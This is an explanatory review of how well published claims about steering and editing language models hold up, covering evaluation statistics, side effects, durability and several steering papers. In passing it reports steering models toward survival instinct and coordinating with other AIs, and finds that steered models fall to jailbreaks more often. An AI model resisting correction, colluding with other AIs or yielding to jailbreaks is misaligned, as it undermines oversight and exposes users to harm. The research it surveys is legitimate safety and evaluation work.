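# Claims of control over AI models: what machine learning abstracts say and what the evidence shows

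## What a claim of control says and how it can be tested

Researchers have many methods for changing how an AI model behaves after its main training. They try to make a chatbot less flattering, correct a fact it gets wrong, remove its knowledge of a book or stop it from stereotyping. When they publish a method, they usually claim that it changes the chosen behaviour or piece of knowledge and leaves the rest of the model more or less as it was. This is a controllability claim. For example, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes its way of altering a model's internal computation as "allowing precise control over the degree of the targeted behavior".

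For that phrase to be true, the targeted behaviour has to change, and by roughly the intended amount, since that is what "precise" and "degree" mean. Anyone who used the method would also be counting on three things not stated in the phrase: that other behaviour, such as the model's arithmetic and its refusal to help a burglar, does not change, that the effect appears with questions and models outside the original experiment, and that it lasts. Each of these five parts needs its own evidence, because success at one is weak evidence for another.

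### How a language model works and where people intervene

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a user asks whether a poem is good. At some point in its reply, the model may give "lovely" a probability of 40% and "clumsy" 2%. A method for reducing flattery has to shift probabilities like these.

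The calculation uses two sets of numbers. The weights, several billion of them even in a small model, are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the intermediate results that the model computes, layer by layer, from the weights and the input text, so they change with the input.

This leaves four places to intervene. The easiest is the prompt, where someone writes "do not flatter the user" ahead of the conversation without editing anything inside the model. But prompts give only coarse control over the strength of a behaviour. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting has no explicit mechanism for increasing a behaviour by degrees.

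Activation steering does have one. In the usual recipe, researchers run the model on examples of a behaviour and on examples of its opposite, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The resulting list of numbers is a steering vector. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the intervention as

h ← h + αv

where h stands for the activations at some layer, v for the steering vector and α for the steering strength. With α at zero nothing happens, and a negative α pushes the other way.

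Model editing computes and applies a change to the weights that makes the model give a new answer about a particular fact. In further training, or fine-tuning, developers supply examples or rewards, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit, without anyone working out the change for a given fact. Alignment training, which developers use to make a model act as they intend, works this way. Many attempts at unlearning also use fine-tuning, to change a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of chosen material.

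### What each part of a claim needs

To test whether the target changes, researchers ask the model the same questions with and without the intervention and compare the answers. The questions should be held out, meaning that they played no role in building or tuning the method, because a method tuned on fifty questions will tend to look good on those fifty.

Multiple-choice questions are popular in these tests because they can be scored without judgement, by comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B". But a steering vector can promote a letter rather than the meaning assigned to it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", then kept the vectors fixed and reshuffled which letter meant what. In all five reshufflings, averaged over four models, the push towards the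 old letter was stronger than the push towards the intended meaning. The opposite was true on another dataset of social judgements, so the result does not hold for steering in general, but a gain on lettered questions is not enough to establish what a vector controls.

Testing a model on free text is closer to how people use it, and can give a different result from lettered questions. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered a model towards accepting changes from its developers and asked it to authorise a more formal tone. The model chose yes when given two lettered options, but when asked without options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This was a single prompt, but Gao and colleagues found similar mismatches in a larger test of two Llama 2 models. Steering towards refusal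 produced a large gain on the lettered questions and no detectable increase in free text, while steering towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did the reverse.

Having people score free-text answers is slow and expensive, so researchers commonly use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the first one's answers. The judge can be biased, and its scores can change with the wording of its instructions, so researchers should compare its scores with human scores on a sample. Many studies skip this step. Gao and colleagues made the comparison on 180 responses and found a correlation of 0.93 between their panel of three LLM judges and the human scores.

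A change in the target also means little without a baseline, a simpler method to compare against. If one sentence in the prompt works as well, an elaborate intervention adds little. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two small Google models. No activation steering method produced a stronger target effect than a well-written prompt without also producing larger side effects. The ranking depends partly on how one averages very different kinds of damage into a single figure, and larger models might give a different result.

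Showing that a method changes a model by the intended amount requires tests at several steering strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that as steering strength rises, the probability of most individual tokens climbs to a peak and then falls, and that the position of the peak depends on the prompt. Tests on eleven real language models matched their predictions. Doubling the steering strength α therefore does not necessarily double its effect, and a strength that suits one prompt may be too much for another.

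*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures error in amount separately from side effects. It treats a request as a movement in a space whose axes are measurable properties of a text, such as reading difficulty and length. Suppose a user wants a text 0.4 units harder to read and no longer than before, and the model returns one that is 0.3 units harder and 0.4 units longer. The change in difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, a miscalibration of 25%. The total movement is 0.5 units (the diagonal of a 0.3 by 0.4 rectangle), and the unrequested change in length is 0.4 units, so the side-effect score is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. In their test, Chang and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ordinary written requests to rewrite texts, and its median side-effect score was 0.72.

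The standard check on the rest of the model's abilities is a capability benchmark, a fixed set of questions such as MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) or GSM8K (school mathematics). A benchmark can detect that a model has become generally worse, but it is a poor test of behaviour closely related to the target, where trouble seems most likely. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore ask for two further checks. Suppose a model refuses too much, and will not even explain how to make a prop knife for a play, so it is steered to be more obliging. The first check is whether it still refuses requests that really are harmful. The second is whether it still refuses them when the user adds a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safeguards. In their experiments, the steered models passed the benchmarks and mostly still refused plain harmful requests, but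 jailbreaks worked on them much more often. Of the twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight had included some check of fluency or general ability, two had looked at closely related behaviour, and none had tested whether that behaviour survived an attack.

Jailbreaks are partly a test of whether control holds on other inputs, and changing the language of the prompt is another. When Yang and colleagues moved from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the target effect often survived but the side effects grew, with answers becoming less fluent and less relevant to the question. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched four models for the layer where steering worked best and found it around the middle in three and distinctly later in the fourth. A steering method tuned on one model may therefore need retuning on another.

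Durability is the part of a claim of control that researchers test least often. A steering vector acts only while someone is adding it, so durability matters mainly for changes to the weights, which companies go on fine-tuning for new tasks. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated material and asked about the facts again. They tested 254 configurations, and the edits' success rate usually fell after fine-tuning. In one of the worst cases, a Llama 2 model with a thousand edits, it dropped from 93% to 50%.

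### How many questions are enough

A test score is an estimate, because the questions are a sample of all those someone might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula. If a model shows a behaviour on a share p of n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Panickssery and colleagues used 50 test questions per behaviour. For a rate near 50%, this gives

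1.96 × √(0.25/50) = 0.139

or about 14 points either way, so a measured 50% is compatible with anything from 36% to 64%. With 570 questions, the size of their MMLU sample, the margin is about 4 points. Precision is expensive: halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

That margin applies to one score, but a claim of control concerns the difference between two. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin on the difference would be √2 times as wide, or nearly 20 points with 50 questions in each set and about 6 points with 570.

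Using the same questions before and after an intervention narrows the margin of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to giving two students the same exam, so that neither can get an easier one by luck. The more the two sets of answers agree, the more the margin narrows. Say a model gets 25 of 50 questions right before an intervention and 30 after, a gain of 10 points. If five wrong answers became right and nothing else changed, the margin on the gain is about 8 points. If fifteen answers improved and ten got worse, the gain is the same but the margin is back to almost 20 points.

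Even the error bar of 8 is too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual formulas understate the error when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Here the formula puts the gain safely above zero, but if the intervention did nothing and each flip were a coin toss, all five flips would go the same way one time in sixteen, more often than the one in twenty that the 95% convention allows.

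The same arithmetic explains why "no significant change" does not mean "no change". It means only that the data cannot rule out zero change, and a smaller test leaves a wider range of changes possible. Raj tested 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction on 64 GSM8K questions. In 42 of them the confidence interval included zero, so a paper on any one of these could truthfully have reported no significant loss in mathematics. Yet the average score across all 56 fell by 10 points. Some of the 42 may have had no loss, but 64 questions are too few to tell which.

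To support a claim of "no change", a researcher has to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then show that the data rule out a loss that big. Raj did this for three other benchmarks, including MMLU. He set limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points and accepted a steering strength only if the bottom of the 95% interval stayed within the limit on every benchmark. He then froze the settings and tested them on fresh questions. At the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 settings kept both their effect on the target and their capabilities. At the 1-point limit, only 9 of 24 did, though Raj notes that some of those failures may reflect wide intervals more than real damage, even with over a thousand questions per benchmark. The loss in mathematics came from the same 3-point settings, so a guarantee covers only the benchmarks that were checked.

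*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines limits of this kind with a further control, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between these samples is noise, and the researchers can compare it with the differences they care about.

### Three gaps between claim and evidence

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define overstatement as wording that makes a claim stronger than the paper's own evidence supports, either because the evidence is thin or because the claim generalises too far. They treat it as a matter of degree, since such claims are rarely false outright. For example, an abstract would be overstated if it claimed control over a model's "behaviour" when the paper had tested only questions with lettered answers. Readers can find overstatement by comparing the abstract with the results,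 without running a new experiment.

Other claims match their evidence when published but fail or weaken when re-tested. A team that reports 93% success immediately after editing has not exaggerated, even though Cheng and colleagues measured 50% after fine-tuning. The lower figure shows a limit on when the result holds. It is sometimes unclear whether a re-test also shows that the original claim was overstated. Pres and colleagues concluded that some steering methods work less well than their inventors had reported. Whether the original wording was too strong depends on whether the inventors claimed success on their own tests or in general.

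A press release can also claim more than a careful paper does, for example by leaving out the name of the one model tested or by changing "reduced" to "eliminated". The paper is then the evidence to check, and a flaw in the release doesn't count against the experiment.

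## Steering vectors and the claim of precise control

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, showed that two short prompts can be enough to make a steering vector. They call their method Activation Addition. To make a model's text more affectionate, they run the model on the word "Love", record the activations at one layer, do the same with "Hate" and subtract the second set from the first. When a user later types a prompt, they multiply the difference by the steering strength α and add it to the activations of the prompt's opening tokens. The model then carries on from there:

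h ← h + α(h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ stands for the activations on "Love" and h₋ for those on "Hate". In one example, the prompt was "I hate you because". Without steering, the model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and with the vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Such examples show what the method can do, but not how often it succeeds. Turner and colleagues tried various pairs of prompts before settling on good ones, and each example in their longer table is the most striking of three completions. They say so openly and also list failures. In one, contrasting "Love" with a blank instead of "Hate" left GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, as abusive as before.

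Their measurements on GPT-2-XL do support a claim of control over topic. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. The effect was smaller for other topics. Single-word vectors made completions about the chosen topic 5 to 20 percentage points more frequent, according to an LLM judge, except for the "art" vector, which did not produce a gain of that size.

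### One wedding vector and the rest of the model

Turner and colleagues write in their abstract that the method gives control over properties such as topic and sentiment "while preserving performance on off-target tasks". The main test of off-target performance used ConceptNet, a set of nearly 30,000 general-knowledge sentences with a word missing. The right word was among the model's top guesses almost equally often with and without steering.

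That test used GPT-2-XL and the wedding vector. The abstract's results on toxicity and sentiment came from the Love–Hate vector and two other models, OPT and LLaMA-3, on which Turner and colleagues ran no such test. The vector's strength may also matter, because their running example of the wedding vector uses a strength of 1, whereas their searches for good settings usually covered strengths from 3 to 20.

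A test of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, supports the same conclusion as the ConceptNet test and has the same limits. The wedding vector cut GPT-2-XL's perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and changed it by less than 1% on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, instead of using the vector, raised perplexity on the other sentences by 13%. These results are good evidence that a mild topic vector can be selective in one small model.

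The abstract's claim about "off-target tasks" in general overstates the paper's evidence, although nothing in the results suggests that the vector did hidden damage. Turner and colleagues write in the introduction that they "thoroughly test the steered models to verify the preservation of their general capabilities", but they note in their limitations that they have not examined the effect on reasoning.

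### Toxicity and sentiment

To test whether steering reduces toxicity, Turner and colleagues gave the models 1,000 sentence openings from a collection designed to provoke offensive text, and scored the continuations with Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity rater. Steering lowered the average score from 0.134 to 0.112, or about 16%, on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model from Meta. On the newer LLaMA-3, it lowered the score from 0.114 to 0.108, or 5%.

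Steering also made the text less fluent. Turner and colleagues measured fluency by the output's perplexity under another language model; higher perplexity means odder text. Perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8 on OPT, where steering had the larger benefit, and from 6.3 to 6.7 on LLaMA-3.

The abstract also describes the toxicity result as state of the art. The closest competitor was a version of PREADD, a method that adjusts a model's word probabilities by contrasting its predictions under different prompts. It scored 0.122 for toxicity on OPT, with a disfluency of 56.6. But Turner and colleagues took these figures from the PREADD paper, and the two teams generated text with different settings. Turner and colleagues let the model choose only among the most likely tokens, those that together made up 30% of the probability, and penalised repetition, while the PREADD team did neither. Restricting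 the choice of tokens this way tends to make text more predictable, so some of the gap in fluency probably comes from these settings. The teams also used different OpenAI models to score fluency, because the older one was no longer available.

The sentiment test has a similar problem with its comparisons. The task was to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment, and a classifier scored the results. From negative to positive, the unsteered OPT model succeeded 44.5% of the time, and Activation Addition raised this to 56.4%. Another version of PREADD reached a higher rate, 62.4%, on the same model, but its text was far less fluent (67.1 against 21.0, where lower is better), so a user might well prefer Activation Addition. The best score in the table, 66.9%, came from Activation Addition on LLaMA-3, a stronger model, which may account for part of the score. Turner and colleagues ran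 no rival method on that model.

In the other direction, from positive to negative, their table shows two methods that did better than Activation Addition, though they write that only one did, with a large loss of fluency. The other is FUDGE, which uses a separate classifier to guide each word choice. It succeeded 53.2% of the time, against 43.2% for Activation Addition on OPT, with nearly the same disfluency (25.1 and 24.2). FUDGE's figures also come from earlier work, so this comparison is no more reliable than the others.

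### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Panickssery and colleagues, a team that included Turner, thought Activation Addition too erratic: it did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Their alternative, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over hundreds of pairs, so that the peculiarities of any one pair should cancel out. Each pair consists of the same two-option question with a different answer letter at the end. One letter matches the behaviour and the other is its opposite. If a(q, c) stands for the activations at the letter c after question q, then

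v = (1/N) Σ [a(qᵢ, matching letter) − a(qᵢ, opposite letter)]

where the sum runs over the N questions. They add this vector, multiplied by the steering strength, at every token after the user's prompt.

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" claims in its abstract that the method gives "precise control over the degree of the targeted behavior" and "minimally reduces capabilities". The table below gives results relevant to both claims for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The behaviour columns show the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, over 50 test questions. The MMLU columns show the average probability of the correct answer on a general-knowledge test, which was 0.63 without steering.

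| Behaviour | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 | MMLU at −1 | MMLU at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Myopic reward (wanting rewards sooner) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
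| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

For six of the seven behaviours, adding the vector raises the score and subtracting it lowers the score, in some cases by a lot. For sycophancy, subtracting the vector lowers the score, but adding it also lowers the score slightly. The same thing happened when Panickssery and colleagues told the model to be sycophantic (0.57 with the vector subtracted, 0.67 without it, 0.63 with it added) and when they told it not to be (0.55, 0.60, 0.57). A difference of three or four points on 50 questions may be noise, so the safest reading is that adding the vector had no effect.

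"Precise control over the degree" requires being able to predict how much a behaviour will change. The steering vectors usually moved behaviour in the intended direction, but not by a reliable amount. One unit of strength raised the score for coordinating with other AIs by 17 points, while one unit in the opposite direction lowered it by 2. For refusal, the score rose by 8 points and fell by 22. Someone who wanted a particular amount of a behaviour would first have to measure the response for each behaviour and each direction. Panickssery and colleagues also found that higher strengths made the text worse, so they limited the range.

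Panickssery and colleagues also chose the steering layer by trying every layer on the same 50 questions, so the questions were not entirely held out. This favours whichever layer happened to do well on them, but the bias is probably small because the best layers were close together for all seven behaviours.

Their free-text results differ from those on the lettered questions. GPT-4 rated how much of each behaviour the written answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 displayed. As the steering strength went from −1 to +1, the sycophancy rating rose from 0.26 to 0.58 to 1.26, while the refusal rating barely changed (4.60, 4.62 and 4.62).

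To test the capability claim, Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and rewrote them with two options instead of four. Guessing would average 0.50 on such a test, so the unsteered model's score of 0.63 was only 0.13 better than guessing. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score by 0.06, which is more than one would expect from chance on 570 questions, though the paper has no error bars.

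Adding a vector left the average score across the seven behaviours unchanged, while subtracting one lowered it by about 3 points. The largest losses came from subtracting hallucination and sycophancy, the two changes in the table that a developer would most obviously want to make. "Minimally reduces capabilities" is a fair description of adding most of these vectors, but it somewhat understates the losses from subtracting them.

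### Questions on which steering backfires

An average can rise while many individual answers get worse, and neither of the 2023 papers reported results question by question. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reported results for each question for Contrastive Activation Addition, on 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

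For each question, they measured the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the opposite one at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A logit is the raw score that a model computes for a token before turning the scores into probabilities. They then fitted a straight line to the seven differences. A steep upward slope means that the vector works well on that question, and a downward slope means that it pushes the model the wrong way.

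Every dataset contained questions with a downward slope, and in several, almost half the questions had one. Some of this came from the answer format. When Tan and colleagues built the vectors, they made sure that "A" and "B" matched the behaviour equally often, and did the same for "Yes" and "No". Even so, some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer was "A" and others when it was "B". These biases accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets and very little in others.

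A downward slope can be slight and need not change the model's answer, so the result is compatible with the average gains that Panickssery and colleagues reported. The result matters more to someone who steers a chatbot, because each user sees one conversation rather than an average over many.

Tan and colleagues found more encouraging results when they changed the prompt. They built vectors with ordinary prompts, then tested them after adding an instruction for or against the behaviour. Steering worked well on mostly the same datasets in both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama 2 and 0.69 on Qwen (1 would mean the same ranking). But vectors tended, weakly, to carry over less well when the new prompt changed how the unsteered model behaved. This is a concern because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not produce by itself.

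The paper's abstract reports both the failures and the successes, in proportion to the results. It does not mention that all the tests used fixed answer options, a limitation acknowledged in an appendix.

### What predicts whether a behaviour will steer

Changing how the steering vector was built did not remove the wrong-way answers in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven methods on Llama 2 7B across 36 datasets. Some methods added an instruction to show the behaviour or its opposite, some added five worked examples, and some combined these with the usual answer letter. All seven helped on average, and none was clearly the best. Steering still moved the answers to about a third of all questions the wrong way, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

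The recipes performed alike even though their vectors often pointed in different directions. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors for the same behaviour. So the problem seems to lie more in the behaviour, or in the questions used to represent it, than in the recipe.

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the activations that predict whether steering will succeed, and a developer can compute both beforehand. The first is how closely the individual pairs of answers match in direction. Each question yields a difference between its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The average is a good summary if the differences point in roughly the same direction, but it suits few of the questions if they are scattered.

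The other is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the line of the steering vector. Braun and colleagues measure this as

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two groups along that line and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. In datasets of the second sort, a shift along the line is a poor way to turn one kind of answer into the other.

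*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer version of this work, tested whether more examples would help. For most datasets, 150 pairs gave a vector almost identical to the one from 500 (a cosine similarity above 0.95), so a shortage of data is not the main problem. Even among the six datasets that steered best, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the recipe, and among the six worst, around half did.

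Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a single straight direction is too simple to represent the behaviour. The evidence, correlations across 36 datasets in one model, fits that explanation but does not prove it. Unclear questions might equally explain the unreliability.

One of the supporting checks is also weaker than it looks. Braun trained two standard classifiers to find other straight directions, which separated the groups almost completely even in the datasets where steering worked badly. But with 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always divide two groups, however they are labelled, so this check can't show whether a better straight direction exists.

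### Other methods on more models

Most of these experiments used Llama 2, sometimes with one other model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It covered three methods, DoLa, function vectors and task vectors, but not Activation Addition or its contrastive successor. Its results are therefore evidence about whether steering in general carries over between models, but they do not test the figures that Panickssery and colleagues reported.

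DoLa is meant to make a model's answers more factual. It compares the word probabilities at the model's last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours the words whose probability rose most between the two, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. Its inventors had tested it only on the first generation of Llama. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

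Da Silva and colleagues confirmed a gain on the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, from 26% to 32% of questions right. They also corrected an error in the inventors' scoring, and the improvement on a related measure shrank from 23 points to 11. Pythia, an older open model, gained 3 points. None of the other eight models improved, and the largest, Qwen 2 72B, fell from 44% to 39%. Inside the models, they found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to jump at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

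Function vectors and task vectors are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. For example, a prompt might list five countries with their capitals and then name a sixth country. Both methods extract activations from prompts like this and insert them when the model sees only a country, to try to get it to answer with the capital. Da Silva and colleagues counted how often each method recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that the model reached with five written examples. Function vectors did so in 20% of the combinations of model and task with their inventors' settings, and in 52% after a long search for better ones. Task vectors did so in 35%. These figures are favorable to the methods because they use the best layer for each combination.

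Da Silva and colleagues conclude that all three techniques are "extremely brittle" across models and tasks. Their data support this for DoLa, but the phrase is too strong for task vectors, which by their own account worked decently on all seven of the larger models they tried. They looked at architecture and, in one model family, at stages of training, but could not find why a technique works on one model and fails on a similar one. For users, success on one model is therefore only weak evidence that a technique will work on another.

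### How far a model can be steered

In November 2026, Raj published the most thorough test so far of Contrastive Activation Addition. It covers the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues used, on four models of similar size: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. With two directions for each behaviour, that makes 56 cases.

Raj split the questions for each behaviour into three sets. For sycophancy, he used 900 pairs to build the vector, 300 questions to choose the layer and strength, and 300 for the final test. He chose the layer based only on the effect on behaviour. He then chose the strength with the largest effect that stayed within his limit of 1, 3 or 5 points on three benchmarks: MMLU, a set of school science questions and a test of common sense.

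The method's effect on behaviour held up on new questions. Across the 109 different settings that this procedure selected, behaviour shifted in the intended direction by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used to choose them and 12.4 points on new ones. The ranking of settings was also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.945. These results remove the doubt about Panickssery and colleagues' choice of layer and extend their main result to three newer models.

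Raj also asked whether any push of similar size would have done as well, using three kinds of control:

- random vectors of the same length as the real one
- vectors built from the same examples, with the "matching" and "opposite" labels swapped at random
- random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did

On average, each kind shifted the behaviour by less than half a point. The last kind is the most demanding test, because it rules out steering working merely by disrupting the model. Some individual vectors with swapped labels had sizeable effects, as would be expected if the swapping happened to leave part of the real direction intact. The vector that the method adds to a model is therefore specific to the behaviour, as its inventors claimed.

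Keeping capabilities intact was harder. With a capability limit of 1 point, Raj's procedure found no usable strength in 32 of the 56 cases and left the model unsteered. In the other 24, the effect on behaviour held up on fresh questions 23 times, but only 9 cases also stayed within the capability limit. None of the three Llama 2 cases did. With a limit of 3 points, 55 cases had a usable strength. The effect on behaviour held up in 48 of them, capabilities stayed within the limit in 44, and 40 passed both tests (72.7%). Relaxing the limit to 5 points made little further difference, with 43 of 56 passing (76.8%).

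Whether the method "minimally reduces capabilities" therefore depends on how much loss counts as minimal. Someone who can accept a loss of 3 points has a good chance of finding a setting that works, but someone who needs the loss to stay under 1 point usually won't find one, or won't be able to show that they have.

With the 3-point settings, scores on GSM8K fell by 10 points on average, though only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear fall individually. Turner and colleagues had not examined this kind of ability. The same settings also made the models worse at predicting ordinary encyclopedia text, raising perplexity by 6.6% on average. The increase was larger when the push was stronger relative to the normal size of the activations.

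Steering one behaviour can also change others. Raj steered each behaviour with a fixed strength at seven depths in each model and measured the other six behaviours. The unintended change averaged 3.6 points at 42% of the way through the layers, and no more than 1.6 points at the other depths. In three of the four models, the procedure had also placed most of the vectors at 42%, so steering in those models seems to affect other behaviours most close to where it works best.

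Steering vectors only partly transferred to new subjects. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on questions about politics, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and was distinguishable from chance in 9 of those 14. Vectors that clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other. Hallucination vectors shifted answers on TruthfulQA in the intended direction in 7 of 8 cases.

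All of this comes from questions with fixed answers. For free text, Raj wrote no new vectors and kept the 3-point settings, with 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. An LLM judge, which did not know whether a response came from a steered model, scored how much of the behaviour each response contained, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
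| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering could make the models refuse less but not more. It could neither increase nor reduce hallucination as intended, and the vector meant to reduce made-up claims slightly increased them. Raj used few prompts and did not compare the judge's scores with human ones, so small differences mean little.

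Llama 3.1 was sometimes still writing when it reached the 4,096-token limit, a cruder failure that can be detected without a judge. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts with the refusal vector subtracted and on 5 of 24 with the hallucination vector added, although both settings had been chosen to protect the model's capabilities. Of the three behaviours tested here, only sycophancy both rose and fell with steering strength, yet it was the only behaviour that did not rise with steering strength in Panickssery and colleagues' lettered questions.

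## The 512-concept steering study and its press releases

Panickssery and colleagues tried their steering vectors on seven behaviours. In "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models" (*Science*, 19 February 2026), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin tried to steer language models towards 512 concepts. The concepts fell into five classes: fears (of marriage or buttons, for example), moods, places to be fond of, fields of expertise and famous people to imitate. Two of the researchers' universities announced the results in press releases, MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* and UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026).

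Neither release includes a success rate. Yet three weeks earlier, on 30 January, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) had reported that the settings from the *Science* study scored 49.3% across the 512 concepts on an 8-billion-parameter model, and about 10% on fears. The paper's improved method scored about 95% on the same test. Radhakrishnan was also one of the lead researchers on the *Science* study.

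### From prompts to a direction

To find the direction for a concept, the researchers start with everyday statements such as "Life is what you make of it" and ask the model for its thoughts on each. In half of the prompts, they first tell the model to play a part, such as someone who is afraid of marriage. Davarmanesh and colleagues used 400 prompts per concept, and MIT News describes an example with 200.

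The researchers run the model on all the prompts and record its activations at every layer. Each token in a prompt has its own activations, so they also have to choose which token's activations to record. Every prompt to a chat model ends with the same few formatting tokens, which signal that it is the model's turn to write. The *Science* team always used the same one of these tokens.

A Recursive Feature Machine, a prediction method that Belkin, Radhakrishnan and Beaglehole had described in *Science* in 2024, then learns to tell the two groups of prompts apart. Each prompt has a label, 1 if it contains the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. To predict the label for some activations x, the machine takes a weighted sum of their similarities to the activations z of each training prompt, where similarity is

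K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much a difference in each direction counts. At first all directions count equally. After a round of training, the machine computes the gradient ∇f at each of the n examples, which is the direction in which a small change in the activations would change the prediction fastest. It then sets

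M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

and trains again with the new M.

If the activations consisted of only two numbers and the instruction affected only the first, the gradient might be (2, 0) at every example, and M would then have 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, two prompts whose activations differ only in the second number would be at distance zero, so that number wouldn't affect the machine's predictions. After several rounds, the researchers take the direction with the most weight in M (its top eigenvector, here (1, 0)) as the steering vector for the concept. The opposite vector, (-1, 0), is also a top eigenvector, so they choose the sign that matches the labels.

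This produces one vector per layer. To steer, the researchers add all of the vectors, each at its own layer and at every token, whereas Panickssery and colleagues had steered at a single layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the follow-up, this method changes 31 of the 32 layers. The researchers skip the first because steering it made the strength hard to tune. UC San Diego reports that finding the patterns for a concept and steering with them took less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

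### How the test counts a success

Each class of concepts has five questions. One question for fears is "What is the scariest thing in the world?", with a request to answer in 20 words or less. The steered model answers each question at several steering strengths, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each answer 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it does not. Davarmanesh and colleagues took this procedure from the *Science* study. They keep the highest score for each question, average over the five questions to get a score for the concept, and average those scores within each class.

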